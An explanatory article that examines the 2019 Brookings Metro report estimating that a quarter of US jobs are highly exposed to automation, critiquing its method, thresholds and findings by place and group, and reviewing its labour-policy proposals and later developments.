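# Brookings Metro's 2019 Report on Automation, AI and US Jobs

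## How the report reached its figure of one quarter of US jobs

In January 2019 the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, published *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how machines had changed American work since 1980 and how they might change it in the coming decades. Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) estimated that about 25 percent of US jobs, some 36 million, were highly exposed to automation. They counted a job as highly exposed if machines could technically do 70 percent or more of its tasks. The figure measures how far the work Americans did in 2016 overlapped with what machines could do, and is not a forecast that 36 million people will lose their jobs.

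Mark Muro, Robert Maxim and Jacob Whiton wrote the report at Brookings' Metropolitan Policy Program, which studies the economies of cities and regions. Their funders included Microsoft, Bank of America, the Arconic Foundation, the Central Indiana Corporate Partnership and its BioCrossroads initiative, and the individual donors Mario Morino and Antoine van Agtmael. Microsoft sells automation software, so it had an interest in the subject. But the ratings that determine the result came from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, rather than from the funders or the authors. The institute had published its own study of automation two years earlier.

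### Do machines replace jobs or tasks?

The Brookings report was part of a debate that had taken off in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to those labels, using nine traits of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it requires. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and they counted those above 0.7 as high risk.

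Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in 2016 with a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They objected that people with the same job title often do quite different work, and that many workers in occupations classed as high-risk spend part of the day on things machines do badly, such as dealing with other people. So they used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and estimated the risk for each person. They estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk.

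That objection drew on a 2003 argument by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who said that research on how computers affect employment should look at the tasks people do at work instead of the skills they bring to it. In their view, a job is a bundle of tasks, of which machines do best at those with rules clear enough to program, and people continue to do the rest.

Muro and colleagues adopted this task model, in which automation can either reduce or increase the number of jobs. A machine that takes over half of a worker's tasks can make the remaining half more valuable. It can also make the product so much cheaper that demand rises and employers need more people. Muro and colleagues cite the economist James Bessen on nineteenth-century weaving, where mechanised looms cut the price of cloth and the number of textile jobs rose. Bessen also reviewed the 270 occupations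 in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute to automation. If the task model is right, a high share of automatable tasks is not enough to predict whether an occupation will shrink or grow.

### How McKinsey rated each occupation

McKinsey's study *A Future That Works* (2017), by James Manyika and colleagues, supplied a number between 0 and 100 percent for each of more than 800 occupations. McKinsey called this number the occupation's technical potential for automation.

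The researchers first used the US Department of Labor's job descriptions to break each occupation into activities, about 2,000 across the economy. A retail salesperson, for instance, greets customers, answers questions about products, keeps the shop floor clean and processes sales.

They then assessed which of 18 capabilities each activity requires, and at what level. The capabilities include sensory perception, fine motor skill, logical reasoning, understanding language and sensing other people's emotions. An activity might not need a given capability at all, or might need it below the level of the median person, at that level, or at the level of the best quarter of people.

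The researchers then judged what level existing technology had demonstrated in each capability. They counted an activity as automatable only if technology reached the required level in every capability the activity needed. For example, an activity that calls for ordinary dexterity and excellent social judgement would not count if machines could manage only the dexterity.

Last, they weighted the activities by time. An occupation's automation potential is the share of its working hours spent on activities that machines could technically do. For retail salespersons, that share is 47 percent.

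An activity is rated as automatable even if the machine would cost far more than the worker, or if law or custom would keep a person in the job. McKinsey considered these factors separately, in scenarios of how fast employers might adopt the technology. McKinsey divided jobs into activities but assigned the same mix of activities to everyone with the same job title, so the objection that Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn raised against Frey and Osborne still partly applies.

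### From ratings to numbers of jobs

To these ratings the Brookings authors added employment data from EMSI, a company that compiles labour-market statistics out of official sources. EMSI's figures gave the number of workers in each of 784 occupations, for the country and for every state, metropolitan area and county. (McKinsey's list was slightly longer, so the authors merged some of its occupations into broader groups.) They could then calculate an employment-weighted average for any place or group:

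average automation potential = sum over all occupations of (workers in the occupation × its automation potential) ÷ total number of workers

Their other main statistic is the share of workers whose occupation is rated in the high band. An imaginary town of 100 jobs shows how the two statistics differ. The ratings in the table are Muro and colleagues' published ratings for these occupations, but the numbers of workers are invented.

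| Occupation | Workers | Automation potential | Workers × potential | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation workers | 20 | 91% | 18.2 | High |
| Delivery drivers | 10 | 78% | 7.8 | High |
| Retail salespersons | 30 | 47% | 14.1 | Medium |
| Registered nurses | 20 | 29% | 5.8 | Low |
| Software developers | 20 | 8% | 1.6 | Low |
| Whole town | 100 | 47.5% | 47.5 | 30% of jobs high |

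The products add up to 47.5, so the town's average automation potential is 47.5 percent. Thirty of its 100 workers, the food preparation workers and the drivers, are in occupations rated at 70 percent or more, so 30 percent of its jobs are at high exposure. If all 100 people instead worked in an occupation rated at 47.5 percent, the average would be the same, but the town would have no high-exposure jobs. The average measures how much of the town's total work machines could do, while the 30 percent is the share of workers whose own jobs machines could mostly do.

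For the United States as a whole the average came to 46 percent. Muro and colleagues sorted the jobs of 2016 into three bands:

| Exposure | Tasks machines could do | Share of US employment | Jobs in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% or more | 25% | 36 million |
| Medium | 30% to 70% | 36% | 52 million |
| Low | below 30% | 39% | 57 million |

Only 4 percent of employment, about 7 million jobs, was in occupations with an automation potential above 90 percent, and only half a percent of the workforce, 740,000 people, worked in occupations that machines could do entirely. The authors found this reassuring. It fits with McKinsey's and the OECD's findings that few jobs can be fully automated, but the agreement with McKinsey is hardly independent evidence, because the report used McKinsey's ratings.

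### The 70 percent line

The number of jobs that count as highly exposed depends on where the high band begins, and the report contradicts itself on whether the data support starting it at 70 percent. In the methods chapter, the authors acknowledge that this threshold is "mostly arbitrary". They say they kept it because other studies use it, though their own statistical tests pointed to a more realistic threshold between 75 and 85 percent. But in an endnote to the findings, they report that a fresh check of the same data found a distinct break just above 70, which they think gives the threshold some empirical support.

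The endnote supports the threshold less than it may appear to. A break in the data presumably means that few occupations have ratings near that point, so moving the threshold by a percentage point or two would reclassify few jobs. But the break doesn't show that anything different happens to workers once machines can do 72 percent of their tasks instead of 68, and the report itself says that the threshold has no grounding in theory.

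Larger shifts in the line can change the result considerably. In the imaginary town, a line at 75 percent leaves 30 percent of jobs at high exposure, but a line at 80 excludes the delivery drivers and cuts the share to 20 percent, even though the town's jobs and its average of 47.5 percent are unchanged. Both lines are within the range that the report calls more realistic. Nationally, 25 percent of jobs are above a line at 70 and 4 percent are above a line at 90, so about 29 million of the 36 million high-exposure jobs lie between the two. A line stricter than 70 could therefore have produced a headline figure much smaller than one quarter.

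Muro and colleagues trace their 70 percent cut-off to Frey and Osborne, who applied it to the probability that an occupation as a whole is automatable. The Brookings report applies it to the share of tasks within an occupation. The same job can score very differently on the two scales. Frey and Osborne put the probability for retail salespersons at 92 percent, well inside their high-risk group, whereas McKinsey's rating of 47 percent puts them in the middle of Brookings' medium band. The gap between Frey and Osborne's 47 percent of employment and Brookings' 25 percent therefore does not show that the danger roughly halved. The OECD's 9 percent is not comparable with the Brookings figure either, because Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn also applied a 70 percent cut-off to an estimated probability.

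### What the calculation leaves out

The authors discuss their other reservations at some length. The most serious is probably that they count only existing jobs. They could not estimate how many new occupations would appear, or where, and they note that occupations with new job titles accounted for half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007. A method that counts only the tasks machines take over will tend to give gloomy results, whatever the eventual balance between jobs lost and jobs created.

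They also warn that employers rarely adopt everything that is technically possible, so their estimates are an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one". This seems right about adoption, but the 25 percent figure is an upper bound only for the technology that McKinsey had assessed. The ratings reflect what machines had demonstrated by about 2017, and the share of tasks machines could do rises as they improve. McKinsey later raised its own estimates.

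The Brookings figures also leave out local differences in adoption. McKinsey rated occupations for the whole country, so a nurse in Toledo has the same automation potential as a nurse in Boston. Any difference between the two cities in the figures comes from their different mixes of jobs. The authors were sure that some regions would adopt the technology faster than others, but they didn't have good enough data to say which.

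McKinsey's ratings cover industrial robots and ordinary office software along with AI, and can't be broken down by technology. Despite the report's title, then, the 25 percent is not an estimate of the effect of AI alone. Ten months later, in *What jobs are affected by AI*, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) acknowledged that AI's specific effect on the labour market had been difficult to measure, and used a measure based on patents instead.

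### 2030, or no date at all

The report is unclear about when the quarter of US jobs is supposed to be highly exposed. In their summary, Muro and colleagues write that high exposure will come "in the coming decades" and medium exposure "by 2030". Their methods chapter defines automation potential as the share of tasks that machines could do by 2030 or in the decades after it, using technology already demonstrated. The notes to the appendix tables define it more simply as the share of tasks that machines could do "with current technologies", and give no year.

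The appendix's account is more accurate. The calculation combines McKinsey's ratings of demonstrated technology with a count of the jobs that existed in 2016. Neither input refers to 2030, and no step projects the result forward. The 25 percent figure describes the mid-2010s, when machines could in principle already do most of the tasks in those 36 million jobs, but employers were mostly still paying people to do them.

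McKinsey gave distant dates for its adoption scenarios. In Brookings's summary, technical potential would advance substantially by 2030 and reach its full extent between 2040 and 2050, while actual adoption would begin to pick up by 2045 and be complete no earlier than 2065. Brookings took some comfort from this and suggested that preparing workers might be a matter of generations instead of years. McKinsey has since brought its dates forward, but the sources available in January 2019 gave no basis for expecting that machines would actually be doing most of the work in a quarter of American jobs by 2030.

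Some of the coverage nonetheless focused on 2030. IndustryWeek's *The Effect of AI Across the US and How to Adjust* said that about 25 percent of US employment would have experienced high exposure by 2030, although the summary had given that date for medium exposure. Refrigerated & Frozen Foods' *Report forecasts automation's impact on US workforce through 2030* used the word "forecasts" in its headline, but its text explained that the report was about changes in occupations, not net job losses. CityLab (2019) left the percentage out of its opening summary, which said that the new wave of automation might prove less bleak overall than some people feared but would probably fall much harder on certain people and places.

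## Which workers and places the report found most exposed

Muro and colleagues first looked at how American jobs fared from 1980 to 2016, which they call the IT era, as computers spread through offices and factories. The jobs that fared worst were mostly in the middle of the pay scale. For the decades after 2016, which they call the AI era, they estimate that the lowest-paid jobs are the most exposed.

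### Routine work from 1980 to 2016

The report's backward-looking analysis uses census data that the economists David Autor and David Dorn assembled for a 2013 article on the growth of low-skill service jobs. Their files ended in 2012, and Brookings extended them to 2016. The data follow 330 occupations across 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. The zones cover the whole US mainland, including rural areas.

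Autor and Dorn had used Department of Labor job descriptions to sort occupations by main type of task. Routine occupations, such as clerical and factory work, consist mostly of repetitive steps that a programmer can write as rules. Abstract occupations, such as management, require problem-solving and persuasion. Manual occupations, such as construction and many service jobs, require dexterity and dealing with people, often in surroundings that are hard to control.

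Between 1980 and 2016 the US economy added a net 54 million jobs. The number of jobs per 100 people over 16 rose slightly, from 55 to 57, so computers did not bring a general shortage of work. But when Muro and colleagues ranked occupations by their 1980 pay, they found that both employment and wages had grown fastest at the two ends and slowest in the middle, among workers such as production helpers and clerks. These middle-wage jobs also involved the most routine work, which is the easiest to program.

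Places with a lot of routine work in 1980 changed the most. Routine occupations made up 37.7 percent of employment that year in Detroit and 37.6 percent in Greensboro, North Carolina, both manufacturing centres. The share was also above 30 percent in New York, San Francisco and Washington, which had many office clerks. Over the next 36 years, many workers without a college education in such places moved into low-wage services such as food service, cleaning, security and child care. The share of these workers in such jobs rose by more than 12 percentage points in Chicago, Pittsburgh and New York, among others. It rose by only about 4 points in Las Vegas, Raleigh and Modesto, California, which had started with less routine work.

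The report concludes that technology "drove" this polarisation, but its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. It acknowledges that routine jobs were also the easiest to move abroad, because a company that can write down the steps of a job can hand them to workers in another country. Cheap imports arrived in the same period and hit many of the same places. In the report's regression, a zone's share of routine work accounts for about 87 percent of the variation in its share of manufacturing, so comparing places cannot easily separate the effect of computers from that of foreign factories. The office cities are probably better evidence for the report's view, since imported goods don't replace clerks. But even there, growing wealth would have created demand for restaurant staff and cleaners whatever happened to clerical work.

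### From the middle of the pay scale to the bottom

For the AI era, Muro and colleagues applied McKinsey's ratings to the jobs of 2016. The table shows 12 of their 22 occupational groups.

| Occupational group | Average wage | Automation potential |
|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | $23,900 | 81% |
| Production | $37,200 | 79% |
| Office and administrative support | $37,300 | 60% |
| Transportation and material moving | $36,100 | 55% |
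| Construction and extraction | $48,900 | 50% |
| Sales | $40,600 | 43% |
| Healthcare support | $30,500 | 40% |
| Personal care and service | $26,500 | 34% |
| Management | $118,000 | 23% |
| Building and grounds cleaning | $28,000 | 21% |
| Education, training and library | $54,500 | 18% |
| Business and financial operations | $75,100 | 14% |

The report's summary describes jobs in food preparation, production, office administration and transportation as "high risk", meaning that machines could do more than 70 percent of their tasks. On average, only food preparation and production jobs exceed that level. Office administration and transportation fall in the medium band, although they include some highly exposed occupations, such as payroll clerks at 87 percent.

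Individual occupations vary more than occupational groups. McKinsey's ratings range from 100 percent for operators of packaging and filling machines to 4 percent for management analysts. The computer and mathematical group averages 37 percent, but it includes software developers at 8 percent and network support specialists at 62 percent.

Exposure to automation differs quite sharply by education. Occupations that typically require less than a bachelor's degree have an average automation potential of 55 percent, against 24 percent for those that require one. The gap is narrower between workers without a bachelor's degree (49 percent) and those with one (29 percent), presumably in part because some graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree. Even so, 29 percent of workers without a degree are in high-exposure occupations, compared with 6 percent of graduates.

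The main change from the IT era is that the lowest-paid jobs are now the most exposed. In 1980 routine work was uncommon in the bottom fifth of the pay scale, but in the 2016 figures automation potential falls steadily as wages rise. Waiters, taxi drivers and carpenters had largely escaped the first wave of computers, but McKinsey judged that machines could now do much of their work. Accommodation and food services is the most exposed industry, at 73 percent, ahead of manufacturing at 59 percent and transportation and warehousing at 58 percent. Low-wage services had absorbed many people who lost routine jobs after 1980, so automation in restaurants and hotels would threaten the jobs that had replaced factory and clerical work.

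Low-paid jobs vary widely in how easily they can be automated. Food preparation workers earn about $23,000 a year and have an automation potential of 91 percent. Home health aides and housekeepers earn about $24,000, but their ratings are 11 and 18 percent respectively. McKinsey thought machines were poor at looking after people, as aides do, and at working in rooms that are all arranged differently, as housekeepers do. Muro and colleagues therefore expected low-wage employment to shift towards care, security and building maintenance.

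The contrast between the eras calls for caution, partly because the report used a different measure for each. For 1980 it counted the share of jobs that were mainly routine, and for 2016 it used McKinsey's estimates of what machines could do. Some of the apparent shift towards the low-paid may come from the new measure rather than from new technology.

Employers in food service had also made little use of the potential for automation that McKinsey saw. Output per hour in accommodation and food services fell by 0.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2016, while in manufacturing it grew by 2.9 percent. Low wages give employers less reason to buy machines, and McKinsey's ratings don't account for cost. The 81 percent rating for food preparation and serving may therefore be a poorer guide to what employers will do than the 79 percent rating for production, where automation already had a long history.

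Muro and colleagues doubted that well-paid workers would stay safe, citing unfinished research by Michael Webb that suggested AI might affect more of the abstract work that pays well. Ten months later, when they measured AI on its own, they found a different set of workers exposed.

### States and cities

Average automation potential differs little between states, ranging from 42.4 percent in New York to 48.7 percent in Indiana. Every state has shops, schools and hospitals, as well as restaurants, the most exposed industry. States are also large enough for their factory towns and office districts to offset each other. Counties are smaller and more specialised, and their averages range from 31.6 to 64.4 percent. In Elkhart and LaGrange counties in Indiana, for example, more than half of workers are in manufacturing or transportation.

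The report lists among its main findings that automation will be "most disruptive in Heartland states", a group of 19 states defined by the Walton Family Foundation. The average automation potential there is 47 percent, compared with 45 percent in the rest of the country. A two-point gap is weak support for such a strong claim, although the Heartland does contain many of the places that had the most routine work in 1980.

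Metropolitan areas, each a city and the surrounding counties whose workers commute to it, differ more than states do. Among the 100 largest, Toledo, Ohio, has the highest average, at 49.0 percent, and Washington, D.C., has the lowest, at 39.8 percent. Dalton, Georgia, a centre of carpet manufacturing, has the highest average of all 381, at 56.0 percent.

The share of jobs at high exposure varies more between places than average exposure does. Dalton's share, 42.1 percent, is more than twice Washington's 17.7 percent, but its average is only about 1.4 times Washington's. The share can change more than the average because it counts only jobs rated above 70 percent. If a town of 100 workers loses one retail salesperson, rated at 47 percent, and gains one delivery driver, rated at 78 percent, its average rises by only 0.3 points, but its high-exposure share rises by one point.

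The gap between the large metro areas is wider in the report's text than in its appendix. The summary puts Toledo at 50 percent and Washington at 39 percent, a difference of 11 points, but the appendix figures are 49.0 and 39.8, a difference of 9.2 points. The report also says that poorly educated metro areas such as Stockton, California, and Lakeland, Florida, have up to twice the share of jobs with high exposure as places like Washington, but the ratio in its own figures is about 1.6. The order of the cities is the same either way.

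Education tracks exposure across cities as well as across jobs, but with exceptions:

| Metro area | Adults with a bachelor's degree | Average automation potential | Jobs at high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 50.2% | 39.8% | 17.7% |
| San Jose, California | 50.1% | 40.4% | 18.6% |
| Austin, Texas | 42.8% | 44.3% | 21.8% |
| Seattle, Washington | 42.0% | 43.6% | 23.2% |
| Lakeland, Florida | 20.1% | 48.5% | 28.9% |
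| McAllen, Texas | 18.3% | 44.3% | 23.2% |
| Stockton, California | 16.7% | 48.3% | 28.7% |
| Bakersfield, California | 16.3% | 46.9% | 23.2% |

McAllen, on the Mexican border, has fewer than half as many graduates per person as Austin but the same average automation potential. Muro and colleagues do not explain this. Their appendix shows that 44.3 percent of McAllen's jobs have low exposure, compared with 34.5 percent of Stockton's. McAllen may have many care and cleaning jobs, which McKinsey rated low even though they seldom require a degree, and in that case its low exposure would hardly be a sign of prosperity.

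Bakersfield has the same share of high-exposure jobs as Seattle, but its average exposure is more than three points higher because an unusually large share of its jobs, 44 percent, are in the medium-exposure band.

### Why small places rank higher

Smaller communities are generally more exposed. The average worker's job has an automation potential of 48 percent in metro areas with fewer than 250,000 people and 50 percent in rural areas. The most thinly populated counties are an exception, with lower exposure than other rural counties. Small university towns such as Charlottesville, Virginia (43.4 percent), and small state capitals such as Bismarck, North Dakota (43.6 percent), are also exceptions.

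*Small cities face greater impact from automation* (Frank, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which the Brookings report cites, also found that smaller cities were more exposed. The study used 2014 employment data for about 380 US metropolitan areas. It calculated each city's average in the same way as Brookings, but with Frey and Osborne's probabilities instead of McKinsey's shares of tasks. The expected impact was 65 percent of employment in the 50 smallest cities and 60 percent in the 50 largest. These levels are not comparable with Brookings' averages.

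Small cities were more exposed than large ones because they had proportionally more cashiers, whom Frey and Osborne rated as easy to automate, and fewer software developers, whom they rated as hard to automate. Elementary school teachers narrowed the gap, because they were also rated hard to automate and made up a larger share of employment in small cities.

Frank and colleagues then repeated the calculation with the OECD's more cautious ratings. Larger cities still came out less exposed, but the correlation between city size and expected impact weakened from −0.53 to −0.26. Squaring these correlations shows that size accounts for about 28 percent of the variation between cities with Frey and Osborne's ratings and 7 percent with the OECD's. A town's size is therefore a poor guide to its own exposure, even if small towns are more exposed on average. In the paper's preprint, Frank, Sun and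 colleagues (2017) reported that errors in the Frey and Osborne ratings would have to exceed 50 percent for the relationship to disappear. They used "impact" to mean how much workers would have to adjust, with job loss as only one possible form.

Because the two studies agree, the finding about small places is unlikely to be a quirk of McKinsey's ratings. But both apply national ratings to local employment, so they show only that small places have a larger share of jobs rated as automatable. Neither study measured how well a place could cope with losing those jobs.

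### Men, young workers and ethnic groups

The differences between demographic groups, like those between places, come entirely from the jobs people hold.

| Group | Average automation potential |
|---|---|
| Men | 42.6% |
| Women | 39.6% |
| Ages 16 to 24 | 49% |
| Ages 25 to 54 | 40% |
| Ages 55 to 64 | 41% |
| Hispanic | 47% |
| American Indian | 45% |
| Black | 44% |
| White | 40% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 39% |

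Men hold over 70 percent of production jobs and over 80 percent of transportation jobs, while women hold over 70 percent of jobs in health care, personal services and education, where exposure is lower. But women also hold 70 percent of office and administrative jobs, which are more exposed, and this keeps the overall gap in exposure between men and women to three percentage points. The gap is wider in high-exposure occupations, which employ 23.7 percent of men and 17 percent of women.

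Age makes a larger difference. People under 25 are about 9 percent of the workforce but 29 percent of those who prepare and serve food. Many of them will presumably move on to other work, so their 49 percent average exposure reflects an early stage of working life more than a lasting disadvantage. Losing these jobs to automation would still matter, because people first gain experience in them.

Hispanic workers are 15.5 percent of the labour force but hold 32.6 percent of construction and extraction jobs, where machines could do half of the tasks. They hold less than 10 percent of jobs in education and management. Black workers are overrepresented in transportation, which raises their average exposure to automation, but also in health care support, security and personal care, which lowers it.

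The averages for men and women are both below the national figure of 46 percent. This is possible only because the figures come from different data, since an average for all workers has to lie between the averages for men and for women. The national and local figures use EMSI's counts of jobs, while the demographic figures use the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual survey of households. (The report gives the survey year as 2016, but the web summary by Muro and colleagues labels its chart of exposure by age and ethnicity 2017.) In the survey data, the average for all workers must be around 41 percent, and the share at high exposure must be below the 23.7 percent for men, compared with the headline figure of 25 percent. The report does not explain the gap.

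This gap makes groups look less exposed when they are compared with the national average instead of the average in the survey their figures come from. Black workers, at 44 percent, are about three points above the survey average, though below the national average of 46 percent. Hispanic workers, at 47 percent, are about six points above the survey average but only one point above the national one.

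## What the report asked governments to do, and what has been done since

Muro and colleagues expected the next few decades of automation to resemble the last few. There would probably be enough jobs, but many workers and towns would struggle. They proposed five strategies, each aimed at a problem they had found.

| Strategy | Problem | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Embrace growth and technology | Machines will remove some jobs, and nothing guarantees enough new ones | Full employment; more public research on AI |
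| Promote constant learning | Almost every occupation will lose some tasks to machines | Training by employers; learning accounts; aid for short courses |
| Ease adjustment | Some people in the most exposed jobs will lose them | Universal Adjustment Benefit; subsidised jobs |
| Reduce hardship | Much of the work that machines do badly is low-paid | Larger tax credits; wage insurance; portable benefits |
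| Help hard-hit places | Small towns and factory regions are more exposed | About ten regional "growth poles" |

*Automation won't bring an apocalypse*, the authors' short web summary for Brookings, mentions 25 pages of recommendations. But the report's main text neither estimates what the recommendations would cost nor ranks them, so a government that could afford only some of them couldn't tell from it where to start.

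### The case against slowing automation

Muro and colleagues reject the idea that governments should try to slow automation. In a single paragraph, they argue that automation raises productivity, and that higher productivity increases demand for the work people still do.

The report takes this argument from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. When a machine makes production cheaper, customers pay lower prices or owners make more profit. When they spend that money, they create demand for other work.

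How much demand a machine creates depends on how much money it saves. If a firm pays workers $100 to do a task, a machine that does it for $40 leaves $60 to spend on other things. A machine that does it for $95 displaces the same workers but leaves only $5. Acemoglu and Restrepo have used the term "so-so technologies" for machines that barely outperform the workers they replace.

The argument depends on the machines being much cheaper or better than the workers they replace. It also depends on people, rather than more machines, doing the extra work, which becomes less certain as machines become able to do more tasks. And the displaced workers have to be able to get the new jobs, which may be in another city or require a degree. After 1980, many people who lost routine jobs moved into low-wage service work instead.

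Muro and colleagues thought growth would need government support. They wanted the government to appoint Federal Reserve governors who cared more about full employment than about fighting inflation. They also called for public investment in infrastructure, affordable housing and early childhood care in places with high unemployment. They did not consider a slower rollout that would give workers more time to adjust. Their argument is a good reason not to stop automation, but it doesn't show that automating as fast as possible is best.

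### One benefit for every displaced worker

In January 2019 the help that displaced workers could get depended on why they had lost their jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme dating from 1962, offered training and extra income support to people who lost their jobs to imports. Workers displaced by machines had to rely on the general programme under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which was less generous. In fiscal 2015 over half of TAA participants received training, compared with 12 percent of WIOA participants.

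This comparison probably overstates the unfairness. TAA paid extended income support only to people in training, which gave workers a strong reason to enrol. The 12 percent figure also combines two WIOA programmes, and the share was 14 percent in the one for displaced workers. But that programme did miss many people, serving fewer than 2 million participants between 2013 and 2015, when employers displaced 7.4 million workers.

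Brookings Metro proposed a Universal Adjustment Benefit for all displaced workers, whatever the cause of their displacement. The government would automatically enrol them in career counselling, since many never apply for help they are entitled to. Those who needed new skills would get retraining, linked where possible to local employers with jobs to fill.

Displaced workers would also get more income support. Unemployment insurance reached fewer than half of unemployed Americans, replaced less than half of recipients' pay on average, and in some states lasted only 12 weeks. Muro and colleagues wanted every state to pay benefits for at least six months. People in training would receive support until they finished, with a time limit of no less than two years, as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) already allowed.

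All this would cost far more than the country was spending. The United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on "active" labour market policies, which help people find work rather than just replacing their income. That was less than half the share it spent in 1985, and Mexico was the only OECD country that spent a smaller share.

Governments can pay a universal benefit without establishing why a job disappeared, a practical advantage that the report hardly mentions. If a factory buys robots because foreign competitors have undercut its prices, it is hard to say whether its workers lost their jobs to machines or to trade.

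The report acknowledges that the idea was not new. President Clinton proposed a single programme for displaced workers in 1994, and President Obama did so again in his budget for fiscal 2013. Since 2019 the country has moved away from this idea. Congress did not renew TAA after 2022. The economist Harry Holzer explains in *The AI-Jobs Paradox* that workers who had already qualified can still receive benefits, but the government no longer considers new petitions. This has narrowed the gap between the two groups only by reducing help for people who lose their jobs to imports.

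### Denmark's example

The report's main foreign example is Denmark, where employers can dismiss workers fairly easily but the state gives those workers a lot of help. The Danes call this system "flexicurity". Laid-off workers register at a job centre or unemployment fund, which assesses their skills and helps them search. After a certain period, they must accept an offer of training or a temporary subsidised job, or lose some or all of their benefits. The subsidised jobs tend to pay badly, which gives people a reason to find something better themselves.

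Benefits replace up to 90 percent of a worker's previous wage for up to two years in any three. The report put the maximum at about $130 a day, so many people receive a smaller share. Someone who had earned the equivalent of $45,000 a year, or about $173 per working day, would get roughly 75 percent.

Muro and colleagues note that about a fifth of Danish workers change jobs each year, and that Danish unemployment never passed 8 percent in the Great Recession, while the EU's peaked at 10.9 percent. These figures show that generous support is compatible with high employment, but not that flexicurity caused it, because Denmark differs in many other ways. Muro and colleagues also don't give the cost of the system. Denmark was spending about 2 percent of GDP on active labour market policies, some 20 times the American share.

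### Does retraining work?

Muro and colleagues say that career counselling is cheap and consistently raises earnings. For retraining, they rely on a 2005 study of displaced workers in Washington State by the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. A year at community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Technical and quantitative courses raised them by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, and other courses by only 3 or 4 percent. But the workers chose whether to enrol, and those who did may have been more determined or had better prospects anyway.

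A large federal experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning jobseekers in 28 local areas to basic services only, basic services plus individual help from staff, or both plus access to training funds. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Kenneth Fortson, Dana Rotz and colleagues reported that individual help raised earnings over the next 30 months, but adding access to training funds did not raise them further.

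The evidence on TAA is mixed. In a 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor, Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance, and found that participants were still earning less than the comparison group in the fourth year. Benjamin Hyman found more favourable results in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some officials who decided on TAA petitions were more lenient than others, so some workers got into the programme largely by luck. Hyman used this to estimate that TAA raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

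Hyman's method better separates the programme's effect from differences between the workers, and he also follows them for longer. Thirty months is a short time to judge training, because people earn little while they study. But Hyman measured the whole of TAA, including its income support, so the $50,000 isn't a return on training alone. Holzer thinks TAA became quite effective over time, especially when workers received more guidance and trained for well-paid jobs that were in demand.

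The case for automatic counselling is therefore stronger than the case for retraining everyone. Retraining seems to work when it leads to a job that employers are trying to fill, but employers' needs can change quickly. In 2019 Muro and colleagues recommended coding schools and more programming lessons, though they also thought social skills might be more valuable than programming. Holzer writes that people who trained as programmers only a few years ago have begun to face obsolescence.

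### Topping up lower wages

According to the report, about half of displaced workers who return to full-time work earn less than before, and more than a quarter lose at least a fifth of their income. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference for a limited time. Trade Adjustment Assistance included the country's only wage insurance programme, and Muro and colleagues wanted to extend it to all displaced workers.

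Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid workers half of the gap between their old wage and their new one for up to two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000. The Trade Act limited these payments to $10,000 over the whole period, but the report's wording leaves it unclear whether the limit was annual or total. The act also set the minimum age at 50, not 55 as the report says.

For example, a 56-year-old who went from a $45,000 factory job to a $33,000 warehouse job would have lost $12,000 a year in wages. Trade Adjustment Assistance would have paid half of that, or $500 a month, until the payments reached $10,000 after 20 months. Over two years, the worker would have recovered $10,000 of the $24,000 in lost wages.

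Supporters of wage insurance argue that it also gets people back to work sooner, because they can afford to accept a lower-paid job. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested this in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) by comparing TAA workers who lost their jobs just before and just after the qualifying age. They found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and they estimate that the programme paid for itself.

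An earlier Canadian experiment, the Earnings Supplement Project, had weaker results. In the 1990s, researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points and barely reduced spending on unemployment benefits. Wage insurance seems able to speed up the return to work, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the American result comes from older workers who had lost their jobs to trade.

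Muro and colleagues wanted to help people who stay in low-paid work by expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements low wages. In 2019 the credit paid up to about $6,300 a year to families with children, but far less to workers without children. They thought this gap would matter more as automation spread, because many displaced workers are older people whose children have grown up.

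Congress made the change for 2021 only, through the American Rescue Plan Act. The act raised the maximum credit for workers without children from $543 to $1,502. It also lowered the minimum age to 19 for most workers and removed the upper age limit, which had excluded people aged 65 and over.

### Money for short courses

Like displaced workers, people who keep their jobs need new skills, because machines will change their work too. The report argued that employers invested too little in training, even though several studies had found that firms often recover the cost through higher productivity. It suggested a tax credit for training, modelled on the existing one for research.

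The report also proposed lifelong learning accounts, which workers would keep when they changed jobs. Workers, employers and sometimes the state would pay into them, with tax advantages. In a pilot in Maine, workers contributed 40 percent of the money, employers 38 percent, and the state and other sources the rest. Tax breaks are worth most to people with high incomes, so the report recommended that governments pay directly into the accounts of low-paid workers.

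Another proposal was to extend Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to short courses such as community college certificates. Congress did this in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. Since July 2026, the grants have covered job-training courses as short as eight weeks if they meet standards for completion, job placement and earnings. Holzer notes that some non-credit courses are also eligible, and that colleges can usually adapt these faster when employers' needs change.

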